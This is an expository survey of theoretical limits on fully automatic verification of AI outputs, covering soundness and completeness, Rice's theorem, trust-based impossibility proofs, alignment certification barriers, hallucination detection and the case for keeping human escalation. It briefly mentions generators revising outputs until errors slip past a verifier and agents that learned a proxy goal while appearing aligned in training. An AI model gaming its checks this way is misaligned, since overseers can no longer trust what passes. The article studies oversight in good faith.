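# Limits on fully automatic verification of AI outputs

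## What a fully automatic verifier is asked to do

Automatic verification of AI outputs means letting a computer procedure, with no person involved, decide whether an AI system's answer, code or argument is good enough to use. Companies and researchers rely on it because AI systems produce far more than people have time to read. Theorists have proved several limits on what such a procedure can do. The proofs start from different assumptions and rule out different things, but they all bear on whether a procedure that never asks for help can sort right outputs from wrong ones over an unending series of cases.

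### A model that answers and a model that checks

Questions about company accounts make a good example because each has a definite answer and mistakes are easy to miss. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a system on 8,495 questions from the public collection MultiHiertt. One question is how fast service sales grew in a company's Mission Systems segment in the year when that segment's product sales were highest. Product sales peaked in 2018, and service sales fell that year from $4,458 million to $4,380 million, so the answer is a decline of about 1.75%. A model that uses 2017 instead will get the wrong answer even if all its arithmetic is correct.

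In Cho and Sun's system, one language model, gpt-5.4-mini, writes an answer with its supporting calculation. A stronger model, gpt-6-luna, reads the question and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1, with comments. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the first model revises it, for up to ten rounds. If no answer has passed by then, the question goes to a human expert.

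The *generator* is the model that writes the answers. The *verifier* is the procedure that reads a task and an output and returns a verdict, which here means the second model together with the threshold. The verifier can *accept* the output (let it through), *reject* it (block it), or *escalate* the case (send it to a human or some other outside check and use the resulting verdict). An *outside check* is any source of verdicts that the verifier cannot compute itself, such as an expert's judgment, an experiment or a later outcome. The *automation rate* is the share of cases that the verifier settles without escalating. A *fully automatic verifier* must settle every case without escalating.

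Abstaining differs from escalating in that a verifier that *abstains* gives no verdict and nobody else supplies one. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for financial answers that accepts when every applicable test passes, rejects when it can prove a violation, and abstains when the evidence is insufficient. For anyone waiting on the answer, an abstention has much the same effect as a rejection, because the output goes unused either way. Guan and colleagues intend the tool to aid a human reviewer, and its abstentions become escalations once the reviewer takes up the undecided cases.

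### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, and *complete* if it accepts every correct one. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a *false acceptance*. Soundness and completeness are standard terms in the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. A language model used as a verifier can lack both properties. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model working near the limit of its own competence may reject good arguments for no reason or miss the flaw in bad ones.

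A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Guan and colleagues compared their own tool with a language model acting as judge and a baseline that accepts everything. The table gives their counts for 357 multi-step analyses by AI agents, of which 190 were wrong, and 600 answers about totals in company filings, of which 99 were wrong.

| Answers | Verifier | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | No verdict |
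|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent analyses | Accept everything | 167 | 0 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent analyses | Model as judge | 155 | 12 | 120 | 69 | 1 |
| Agent analyses | FinVerify | 69 | 65 | 21 | 135 | 67 |
| Filing totals | Accept everything | 501 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 3 |
| Filing totals | Model as judge | 254 | 247 | 4 | 92 | 3 |
| Filing totals | FinVerify | 484 | 17 | 1 | 94 | 4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge in both cases. It accepted most of the wrong agent analyses but rejected almost half of the correct filing totals. FinVerify came close to having both properties on the filing totals, where it could recompute most answers from figures the companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The judge had no access to those filings, so the comparison somewhat favors FinVerify.

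Cho and Sun's data show the same tension within a single system. Accepting whatever the generator produced in round ten would have left 11.35% of answers wrong. Requiring five scores in a row of at least 0.95 reduced errors among released answers to 5.72% and automated 76.9% of questions. Requiring three perfect scores in a row brought observed errors to zero but automated only 1.3% of questions. That was 13 answers out of 1,000, so the absence of errors is weak evidence of soundness. As a stand-in for expert verdicts, Cho and Sun used verdicts taken from the benchmark's answers after repairing its grading rules.

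Strict soundness, which means never accepting a wrong output, can force a verifier to reject a lot of correct work. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for a verifier that learns as it goes. Suppose it starts with 1,000 candidate rules for telling right from wrong, one of which is correct, and an expert reveals the true verdict after each case. If the verifier follows the majority of the remaining rules, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most about ten mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong output has to reject whenever any remaining rule would reject. For some sets of 1,000 rules, this leads to 999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct work. If one false acceptance is allowed, the total for the same set drops to one mistake.

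A fully automatic verifier is meant to accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one, without escalating any of them. It would therefore be a program that computes correctness. Such a program is easy to write for some tasks. It can check a claimed factorisation of a number by multiplying the factors, and it can use a table of answers for a fixed, finite set of cases. The impossibility results apply only to tasks with an open-ended supply of cases and a kind of correctness that is harder to determine.

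### Three readings of "correct"

The cases arrive as a *stream*, one after another with no fixed end. The stream is *arbitrary* when we assume nothing about how the cases are produced; they may even depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. Being correct on a stream can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement between theorems comes from confusing these meanings.

On the strictest reading, a fully automatic verifier must be right on every input, so it fails if it gives one wrong verdict, even on an input that may never occur. Theorems from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute at all, apply to this reading. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may avoid error by answering "don't know". They prove that if a system is accurate,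 and people assume that it is, then there are problems those people can provably solve and the system cannot.

*Right from some point on* is a weaker standard, under which the verifier may make mistakes, but only finitely many. Suppose a learner sees the multiples of some unknown whole number, listed in any order, and has to name the number. If it always guesses the smallest multiple listed so far, it will be right from the moment the number itself appears, though nothing in the list marks that moment. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to a detector that has to say whether a generator ever produces false statements. It shows that the task is impossible for most collections of possible truths if the detector sees only true examples, but possible for every countable collection if it also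 sees false statements labelled as false. The detector judges the generator as a whole, not each output, and the user never learns whether it has made its last mistake. The mistake bounds in *Verify to Amplify* are stronger in one respect, because they cap the number of errors in advance, but they require an expert to reveal the truth after every case.

The loosest reading, *wrong only rarely*, is statistical. The cases usually come from a fixed probability distribution, and the verifier has to keep its error rate below some small number. This often takes little data. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of labelled examples needed to learn a verifier when one of the candidates is perfect. By its formula, about 1,700 examples are enough to pick, with 95% confidence, a verifier with at most 1% error from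 a million candidates.

A verifier can have a very low probability of error and still fail on the strictest reading. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, start from known theorems showing that, for some choices of what counts as acceptable, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that enough good training data, plus some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, can push the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if half of all inputs are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on, then a model that fails on everything longer than twenty characters fails on infinitely many inputs, but on fewer than one in a million random ones. Their theorem concerns generators, but the same reasoning about infinite sets and small probabilities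 applies to verifiers.

The guarantee's weak point is its assumption of a fixed distribution. Balcan and colleagues observe that a generator that receives a rejection will naturally change the rejected step and try again until something passes. Its later attempts need not resemble the examples behind the guarantee, and each attempt is another chance for an error to get through. Cho and Sun's figures are consistent with this concern. On 1,476 of the harder questions, with the threshold at 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that first passed in a later round. Some of that gap may be because harder questions take more rounds.

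A requirement that a verifier "rarely" accept wrong outputs must also specify what the error rate is a share of. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, measure false acceptances as a share of all wrong outputs, while Cho and Sun measure them as a share of accepted outputs. The second measure also depends on how often the generator is wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and 95% of correct ones. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, it accepts 5 wrong and 855 correct, so 0.6% of accepted outputs are wrong. If 900 are wrong, the same verifier accepts 45 wrong and 95 correct, so nearly a third of accepted outputs are wrong.

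### Scalable oversight and the pull towards removing the human

*Scalable oversight* is research on how to supervise AI systems when people cannot check everything the systems produce, usually by having AI help with the checking. Sometimes an output is too subtle for a person to judge. Often a person could judge any one output given enough time, but there are too many. Cho and Sun's two models produced and scored 88,720 answers in about five hours, for about $317. At five minutes an answer, an expert would need about 7,400 hours to check them, close to four years of full-time work.

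Once an AI checker agrees with the expert nearly every time, the expert's review starts to seem not worth the expense. Each escalation to the expert takes time and money, and most may only confirm what the checker had already suggested. So a checker that was meant to help the expert tends to end up replacing them.

Removing the person saves the cost of an expert, but it also means the automatic check has to decide the cases it is least sure about, which used to go to the expert. It also removes the source of corrections. In the model that Kiyani and colleagues use, every output has a true verdict, but the system gets that verdict only when it runs the expensive check. A system that never runs it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, with nothing in its own records to show it.

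### What "no free lunch" refers to

Discussions of these limits often use the phrase "no free lunch", which refers to several unrelated results. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises David Wolpert's original theorems as showing that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well when every possible problem counts equally. For each world in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks, so averaging over both cancels any method's advantage. But if some worlds are more likely than others, one method can beat another. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) restates the textbook version, which concerns the worst case, not an average, for a learner with too little data.

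*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also uses the "no free lunch" label, but for a different kind of result, a lower bound on how much agents must communicate to roughly agree on a set of objectives. With *M* objectives, *N* agents and a tolerance of ε, the worst case takes at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, even if all the agents are rational, cooperative and free of computational limits. The bound grows with the number of objectives, but it does not show that a verifier must make mistakes. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) uses the phrase for another result, about rules for combining a person's predictions with a machine's.

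Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey sorts impossibility theorems by mechanism. It places Wolpert's under induction, the step from examples to a general rule. Gödel's and Turing's theorems, on which Panigrahy and Sharan modeled their proof, come under deduction. Wolpert's result no longer applies to a verifier that knows some worlds are more likely than others, but that knowledge doesn't make an uncomputable question computable.

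## Impossibility proofs from computability theory

When the outputs are computer programs, no fully automatic verifier can correctly judge how every one will behave. The core idea dates from the 1930s, and its proof takes a few sentences. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply it to AI systems. Some add something new, and some claim more than they prove.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

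A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops; otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen, given the program's code and the input. Suppose some verifier always got this right. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the verifier on the new program's own code. If the verdict is "halts", the program loops forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", it stops. The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists. Writers usually credit this result to Alan Turing, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines that attribution.

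We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Confirming that a program runs forever is harder, because one that has run for a million steps may still stop at the next. No procedure can do this for every program that runs forever. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running the procedure alongside the program and waiting until either the program stopped or the procedure confirmed that it never would.

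Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost anything a user might want to know about what a program does. It covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is whether a program sorts every list correctly. Given any program M and input w, one can write a new program that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then sorts its own list by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly if M halts on w, and otherwise never starts sorting. A verifier that could always tell whether a program sorts correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties of input-output behaviour, but not for properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

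*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this to checking a language model's outputs. A rule about outputs is *decidable* if some program that always halts can tell which outputs break it. If the generator can produce any string of text, a verifier that is both sound and complete exists exactly when the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every verifier is wrong on infinitely many outputs, because a finite number of errors could be corrected with a lookup table to give a perfect verifier. A sound verifier for such a rule must therefore reject infinitely many acceptable outputs. These limits also apply when the verifier is a language model. Random choices don't remove them, because any randomised verifier for an undecidable rule will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

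Amer and colleagues add that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error, so a verifier for an undecidable rule may still be wrong only rarely.

Some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs before they run and enforces three rules. A program must never open a certain safe, its published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos it received, and it must eventually answer every request. Running a program will eventually expose any breach of the first rule, but no procedure can certify every program that obeys it. For the other two rules, no procedure can confirm every breach either. For example, if one report matches the other but ends earlier, the program may still be writing it.

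Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a program that no gatekeeper could clear. The program checks the even numbers above two in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every such number is the sum of two primes, is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program.

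### When the verifier may answer "don't know"

An obvious repair is to let the verifier abstain on hard cases. Panigrahy and Sharan show what this costs, using three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it makes random choices, any answer it gives with non-zero probability must be correct.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if every member of the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and it may be mistaken.
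- A system is a *human-level reasoning system* if it can solve, with non-zero probability, every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A system fails the last definition if it misses even one problem that a person can provably solve. The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses at once.

The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it terminates on every input. The system, A, reads a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version A makes no random choices and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan then construct a program that does the following:

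1. Run A on this program's own code.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so the answer is false and A is inaccurate. An accurate A must therefore output something else, in which case the program returns 0 and stops. The program is then well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be inaccurate. The only output left is "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument and conclude that the program halts, which solves a problem that A cannot solve.

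With a more elaborate program, the proof does not require A to be deterministic or to finish. The program takes as input another program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of A running on P. It first checks that the trace is valid, which always takes finite time. If the trace is valid and ends in "well-behaved", the program runs P on the same input and returns an altered version of P's output. Otherwise, it returns 0. Giving this program its own code as P corresponds to step 1 above. The argument also covers random choices by A, because every possible run of A has a trace.

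One of the two lemmas behind this version is too strong as stated because it omits the assumption that A is accurate. According to the lemma, A can never output "well-behaved" for the program, because the program's output on a certain input would then have to differ from itself. But the program might instead call itself on that input forever and give no output, in which case A would be wrong. The theorem still holds because it already assumes that A is accurate.

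Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to any property covered by Rice's theorem, as long as A always finishes and running A does not by itself give a program the property. They also extend it to time limits. For any limit T, there is a program that people who trust A can easily prove will not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. Letting A give probabilities that need only be right to within 0.25 does not help much either. If A always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, and A has to abstain on it.

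Rice's theorem already implies that a sound verifier must fail to accept some well-behaved programs, and Panigrahy and Sharan describe their main proof as a restatement of Gödel's. They add the role of trust, which yields a specific program that A can't judge and, for anyone who trusts A, a short proof of the right verdict.

That proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate and outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and the people who trusted A have "proved" something false. A cannot use the same assumption, because if it reasoned from its own accuracy to the answer "well-behaved", the answer would be wrong. A second AI system could assume that A is accurate and solve the problem as a person does. The theorem therefore separates A from any reasoner outside it, human or not. Developers could also upgrade A to handle this program, but Panigrahy and Sharan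 point out that the construction then gives a new program that the upgraded system cannot handle.

### Agarwal's three barriers, later two

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) considers certifying an entire AI system as aligned, rather than checking its outputs one at a time. The first version, from March 2026, presents a trilemma. A certification procedure should have *soundness* (it certifies no misaligned system), *generality* (it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs) and *tractability* (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three, and gives a separate barrier for each pair.

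The computational barrier is that exact checking takes too long. For a common type of neural network, checking even simple conditions on the output is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For models that can simulate any program, Rice's theorem rules out exact checking altogether. The representational barrier arises because swapping two neurons inside a network, along with their connections, changes its internals but not its outputs. Agarwal argues that a sound verifier must treat the two versions alike, even though one may be aligned and the other not. The informational barrier is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and the model may misbehave on the rest.

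Agarwal's May 2026 revision, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, replaces the three barriers with two. The semantic barrier combines the NP-hardness result with Rice's theorem, and the statistical barrier concerns finite evidence.

Dropping the representational barrier lost nothing, because the March theorem relied on contradictory assumptions. It assumed, among other things, both that alignment depends only on the output a system gives for each input and that two systems with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment. Agarwal's evidence for the second assumption included game-playing agents that had learned to run to the end of a level when they were supposed to collect a coin there. Those agents behave like well-aligned ones in training but differently later, so their outputs differ on some inputs.

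The semantic barrier holds, but both halves of it were already known. It also undermines the March claim that soundness and generality are compatible if speed doesn't matter, because no procedure, however slow, has both for models that can simulate any program. The May version acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly in this class.

The proof of the statistical barrier has a gap. It assumes the verifier can learn about the model only by trying inputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the model itself. A verifier that reads the model's weights can sometimes check infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if all the weights in the last layer are zero, the network gives the same output for every input. The barrier does apply to a verifier that can only try inputs, but in that case the limit comes from a lack of data.

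### Are complicated outputs impossible to certify?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan (2026) uses this measure in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* to argue that no fixed verifier can certify all acceptable outputs once their complexity is high enough.

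Hasan's theorem shows that, for any fixed, reliable proof system, no statement of the form "x obeys the policy, and the complexity of x exceeds n" is provable once n is large enough. Suppose there were a proof for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement for this n, and print x. The program would contain the rules of the proof system, a search routine and the number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits to write down. If the whole program is shorter than 1,000,000 bits, it contradicts the proof by printing a string that no program that short should be able to print. For large enough n, this contradiction arises in every such proof system.

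The theorem is correct, but it follows entirely from the second half of its statement. Gregory Chaitin had already proved in 1974 that no proof system can establish high complexity beyond some threshold. Hasan then concludes that a verifier cannot certify that complicated outputs *obey the policy*, which does not follow. Suppose the policy requires an output to contain an even number of characters. Most strings of even length are highly complex, yet a verifier can certify every acceptable output by counting its characters. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if the conclusion were true, many acceptable outputs would have no proof to attach.

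Pérez-Acle proves a result of the kind Hasan was after. For any sound set of rules for admitting programs, where a machine can check the evidence for each admission, there is a harmless program that the rules never admit and that is only slightly longer than the rules themselves. This program contains a copy of the rules and searches for evidence that they admit the program itself. If it finds any, it opens the safe. Since the rules are sound, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. This proof also relies on self-reference, as in the halting problem, but the bound on the program's length is an addition to Rice's theorem.

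### Verifiers that check other verifiers

If a verifier may be faulty, a second can check it, but the second also needs checking. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that this regress never ends, so confidence in a proof or software can approach certainty without reaching it. In practice the chain usually stops at one person, whose own workings nobody can verify. Yampolskiy supports the argument with quotations from mathematicians and computer scientists and doesn't state a theorem.

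The regress concerns reliability more than computability, and extra checks can still help. If two verifiers each miss 1% of errors independently, together they miss one error in 10,000. A second verifier adds nothing if it has the same *blind spot* (the set of wrong outputs a verifier accepts) as the first.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to prove the regress as a theorem for AI systems that rewrite their own code. The paper first aims to show that no algorithm can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita then considers a hierarchy of such systems, each supervising the one below. Each supervisor's future reliability is as uncertain as that of the system it supervises, so adding another level never resolves the uncertainty. Gumbau Mezquita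 describes the result as Rice's theorem "one level up".

The first step does not quite establish what the second one needs. It shows that no algorithm can answer correctly for *all* programs, including those that were never safe, but the question can be trivial for systems already certified as safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, the property to preserve is giving an output on every input, and the rewrite deletes every output except the one for input 0. Every system with the property therefore loses it, so "no" is always the right answer for a certified system. The conclusion does hold for some other rewrites. Suppose the rewrite makes the system hang on the first input that originally gave a non-zero output and on every input after it. Predicting whether a certified system will keep the property then requires knowing whether the original system ever gives a non-zero output, which no algorithm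 can determine in general.

A bigger problem with the tower argument is that undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions, not of any single one. Whether a particular supervisor is reliable has a yes-or-no answer, and someone may be able to prove which it is. A developer could put a small, unchanging program at the top of the tower and prove it correct once. Gumbau Mezquita objects that any adequate supervisor must be as powerful and changeable as the system below it, because a weaker one sees only a limited sample of that system's behaviour. But this objection, like Agarwal's statistical barrier, overlooks a supervisor that reads the code. The proof would still rest on assumptions about the hardware and the rules of logic, so Yampolskiy's informal worry remains, though it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

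### Asking for outputs that are easy to check

All these results concern verifiers that must handle arbitrary programs, but a person who commissions a program rarely has to accept an arbitrary one. Someone who needs a program that halts can ask for one that obviously halts and reject any whose behaviour is unclear. Rice's theorem does not rule out this kind of verifier, which is sound but incomplete because it rejects some correct programs that are hard to check.

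Losing them may do little harm. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, Pérez-Acle's number-searching program never opens the safe or publishes anything. An empty loop behaves the same way and any competent checker can clear it, so in that case the user loses nothing by insisting on the loop. Pérez-Acle makes a related point with a theorem about admission. A gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, so it does not have to classify every program. Whether such a list exists depends on how much the gatekeeper must admit.

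Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same idea to AI systems. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out checking an arbitrary model for alignment. Instead, they propose building models only from operations already proven to be aligned, and guaranteeing that every run halts. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps only with one fixed, finite system at a time, since no algorithm can certify a property across every possible finite configuration. That is enough for a developer who releases one fixed system, but the objection matters more if the system can rebuild itself into configurations that nobody has checked. It is also unclear whether anyone can prove that the basic operations are aligned.

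Putting a time limit on programs makes every question about their behaviour decidable, because the verifier can run each one until time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier which is always correct must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so a limit of a century would be impractical. Another option is to monitor programs as they run. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action, and can block it, can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. The monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do. Although it can stop a program from deleting a file, it can't make the program finish its work.

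Undecidability also leaves open how often hard cases occur. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes a fast method for the halting problem on one standard type of simple computer, whose memory tape extends in only one direction. The method gives no answer for some programs, but the share it decides approaches 100% as programs get larger. The answer depends on how one counts programs. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, study programming languages in which programs are about as short as they can be. They find that the fraction of programs that halt never settles to a fixed value, and prove both positive and negative results about approximate solutions.

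Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the troublesome programs are mostly ones built to cause trouble. But a generator optimized to get past a verifier doesn't produce random programs. The proofs show that when a rule is undecidable, every sound and fully automatic verifier rejects some good programs and every complete one accepts some bad ones, but they don't show that a generator will find these programs.

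### What a human can and cannot add

People can't solve the halting problem either, as far as anyone knows. A mathematician given Pérez-Acle's number-searching program in November 2026 could not have said whether it halts. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can recognise truths that no program can prove, which would put human thought beyond computation. Panigrahy and Sharan note that this argument is much disputed, and a central objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would not follow that people can tell which programs halt.

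If a program could instead, in principle, reproduce an expert's verdicts, the verifier and the expert together would be equivalent to one larger program, and Rice's theorem would apply to the pair. They would misjudge some program or never reach a verdict on it. Nobody could write that program with the method used against A, because doing so would require a working copy of the expert, so this limit matters little in practice.

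Escalating cases to an outside check can make the whole system right on every input, provided the check is right on every case it receives. Suppose a verifier runs each program for a million steps, accepts it if it halts, and escalates it otherwise. The verifier never makes a mistake, but the outside check must decide whether the remaining programs ever halt. Theorists call a hypothetical source that always answers such questions correctly an *oracle*. Yampolskiy's classification of possible verifiers includes verifiers with access to an oracle, but human experts are not oracles because they can make mistakes.

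If a rule is undecidable, a verifier that escalates only finitely many of all possible inputs to an expert can't be perfect, even if the expert judges every one of them correctly. A programmer could store the expert's verdicts in a table, making the verifier fully automatic again, and by the theorem of Amer and colleagues it would be wrong on infinitely many outputs. A perfect combination of verifier and expert must therefore be able to escalate infinitely many different cases, and the expert's verdicts must be ones that no program could reproduce in full.

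An imperfect human checker can still help with particular cases. Someone who has good reason to trust A can supply the verdict that A must withhold in Panigrahy and Sharan's construction. A person may also find a proof that the verifier's search missed, or ask for a simpler program. A second AI system could do any of these things, so computability theory gives no special reason for the outside check to be human. Amer and colleagues warn that an approval step by itself is not oversight. The people responsible need the information, time and authority to challenge a verdict or suspend the system.

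The case for human review is stronger when the right verdict depends on information that is not in the output. A verifier may be able to prove that a program sorts a list by date, but no amount of computation on the code will reveal that the customer wanted it sorted by price.

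## Impossibility proofs from missing information

A verifier with unlimited computing power can still be wrong because it lacks a fact. The proofs of this are shorter than those from computability theory, and they apply even to questions with simple, definite answers.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses the example of a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded on mitochondrial decay. Suppose a generator answers that decay speeds up with age. In world A, Dr. Yamamoto published the study and reached that conclusion, so a verifier should accept the answer. In world B, there is no such study, so the verifier should reject it. If the question, the answer and everything the verifier has seen before are the same in both worlds, the verifier will give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one of them.

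Random choices don't help the verifier. If it accepts with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in world A and *p* in world B, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in one of them.

Mason and Anand prove their version for the generator. An honest generator should give the right answer in world A and abstain in world B, each with probability at least 1 − ε. A generator that sees only the question behaves identically in both worlds, so these probabilities would sum to at least 2(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, that sum exceeds 1, which is impossible because the generator can't both answer and abstain. The theorem need not apply to a generator that searches a library catalogue first, because the search may give different results in the two worlds.

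The argument shows that every verifier fails in some possible world, which need not be the actual one. A verifier that accepts the answer about Dr. Yamamoto makes no mistake if the study exists. Repeated mistakes require a continuing supply of new cases that earlier ones don't settle. With 100 unrelated cases of this kind, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds. Any fixed list of verdicts is right on every case in one of these worlds and wrong on every case in another, and the average over all of them is 50 correct verdicts.

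### The no-free-lunch theorem for learners

Past labelled examples help only if something connects them to new cases. The textbook no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. Suppose there are 2*m* possible cases, a learner sees the right verdicts on *m* cases drawn at random, and any pattern of right verdicts is possible. Then every learning method has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some pattern, even though another method would make no errors on that pattern.

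*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) outlines a proof. Suppose there are 2*m* equally likely cases and the learner has *m* labelled examples. The examples cover at most half of the cases, so a new case is one the learner hasn't seen with probability at least 1/2. Across all possible patterns of verdicts, an unseen case is equally likely to have either verdict, so the learner gets it wrong half the time whatever method it uses. Its average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and at least one pattern must produce an expected error that high. For example, with 1,000 possible outputs and 500 labelled examples, some pattern gives the learner an expected error of at least 25%.

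The method that makes no errors on that pattern assumed the right pattern from the start. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that no method relying purely on data can succeed in all circumstances. Some methods are still strictly better than others, although none is best. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from the averaged version of the theorem.

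In the theorem's worst case, all cases are equally likely. *Overfitting has a limitation* shows that the theorem no longer holds if we know that the distribution is concentrated enough. The number of examples that suffices then depends on the distribution's Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, and can be far below the number of possible cases. If nearly all questions to a system come from a few dozen types, a learner can have a low average error without seeing the rest, but it may still be wrong on the rare questions.

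The other important assumption is that any pattern of verdicts is possible. Designers usually know enough to rule some patterns out. For instance, they may know that the right rule is on a certain list.

### Karbasi's detection game

Karbasi and colleagues study what happens when the detector starts with such a list. They treat the truth as a set of statements, and call any output outside that set a *hallucination*. The detector and an adversary play the following game:

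1. The adversary secretly picks the true set, *K*, from a known list of candidates *L*₁, *L*₂, and so on. The list may be infinite. The adversary also picks *G*, the set of all statements the model can output.
2. At each step, the adversary reveals one statement from *K*. Repeats are allowed, but every statement in *K* must appear eventually.
3. The detector may ask, for finitely many statements, whether the model can output them. It can also test whether any given statement belongs to any given candidate.
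4. The detector outputs either "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate".

The detector succeeds if all its verdicts are right from some step on. It has unlimited computing power, but nobody tells it whether its verdicts are right. Detection is possible for a list of candidates if a single detector succeeds for every *K* on the list, every *G* and every order of examples.

An example with whole numbers shows how detection can fail. Suppose the true set is either {1, ..., *n*} for some *n*, or all the natural numbers, and the model outputs every number. The model hallucinates if the true set is finite, but not if it contains all numbers. Suppose some detector always succeeds. The adversary then proceeds as follows:

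- It reveals 1 again and again. So far the examples fit the true set {1}, for which the model hallucinates. The detector must therefore output "hallucinates" at some point, or it would fail if the true set were {1}.
- Once that happens, the adversary reveals 2 again and again. The examples now fit {1, 2}, so the detector must output "hallucinates" again.
- The adversary then moves on to 3, 4 and so on, each time waiting for the same verdict.

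Every number eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of the set of all natural numbers. If that is the true set, the model never hallucinates, but the detector outputs "hallucinates" infinitely often. Therefore, no detector can succeed on this list of candidates.

The detector in this example has complete information about the model, which outputs the same numbers whatever the truth is. But at every step, the examples fit both a finite true set and the infinite one. The two-worlds argument therefore applies again, and here it shows that the detector can't be guaranteed even to become right eventually and stay right.

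The construction also works against a verifier that judges one output at a time. The adversary reveals only 1 and keeps asking about the output 2 until the verifier rejects it. It then reveals 2 and asks about 3, and so on. If the true set contains all numbers, all these rejections are wrong.

### Why detection is as hard as naming the truth

In *language identification in the limit*, a problem E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s, a learner must name the true set from examples and be right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of candidate sets exactly when identification is.

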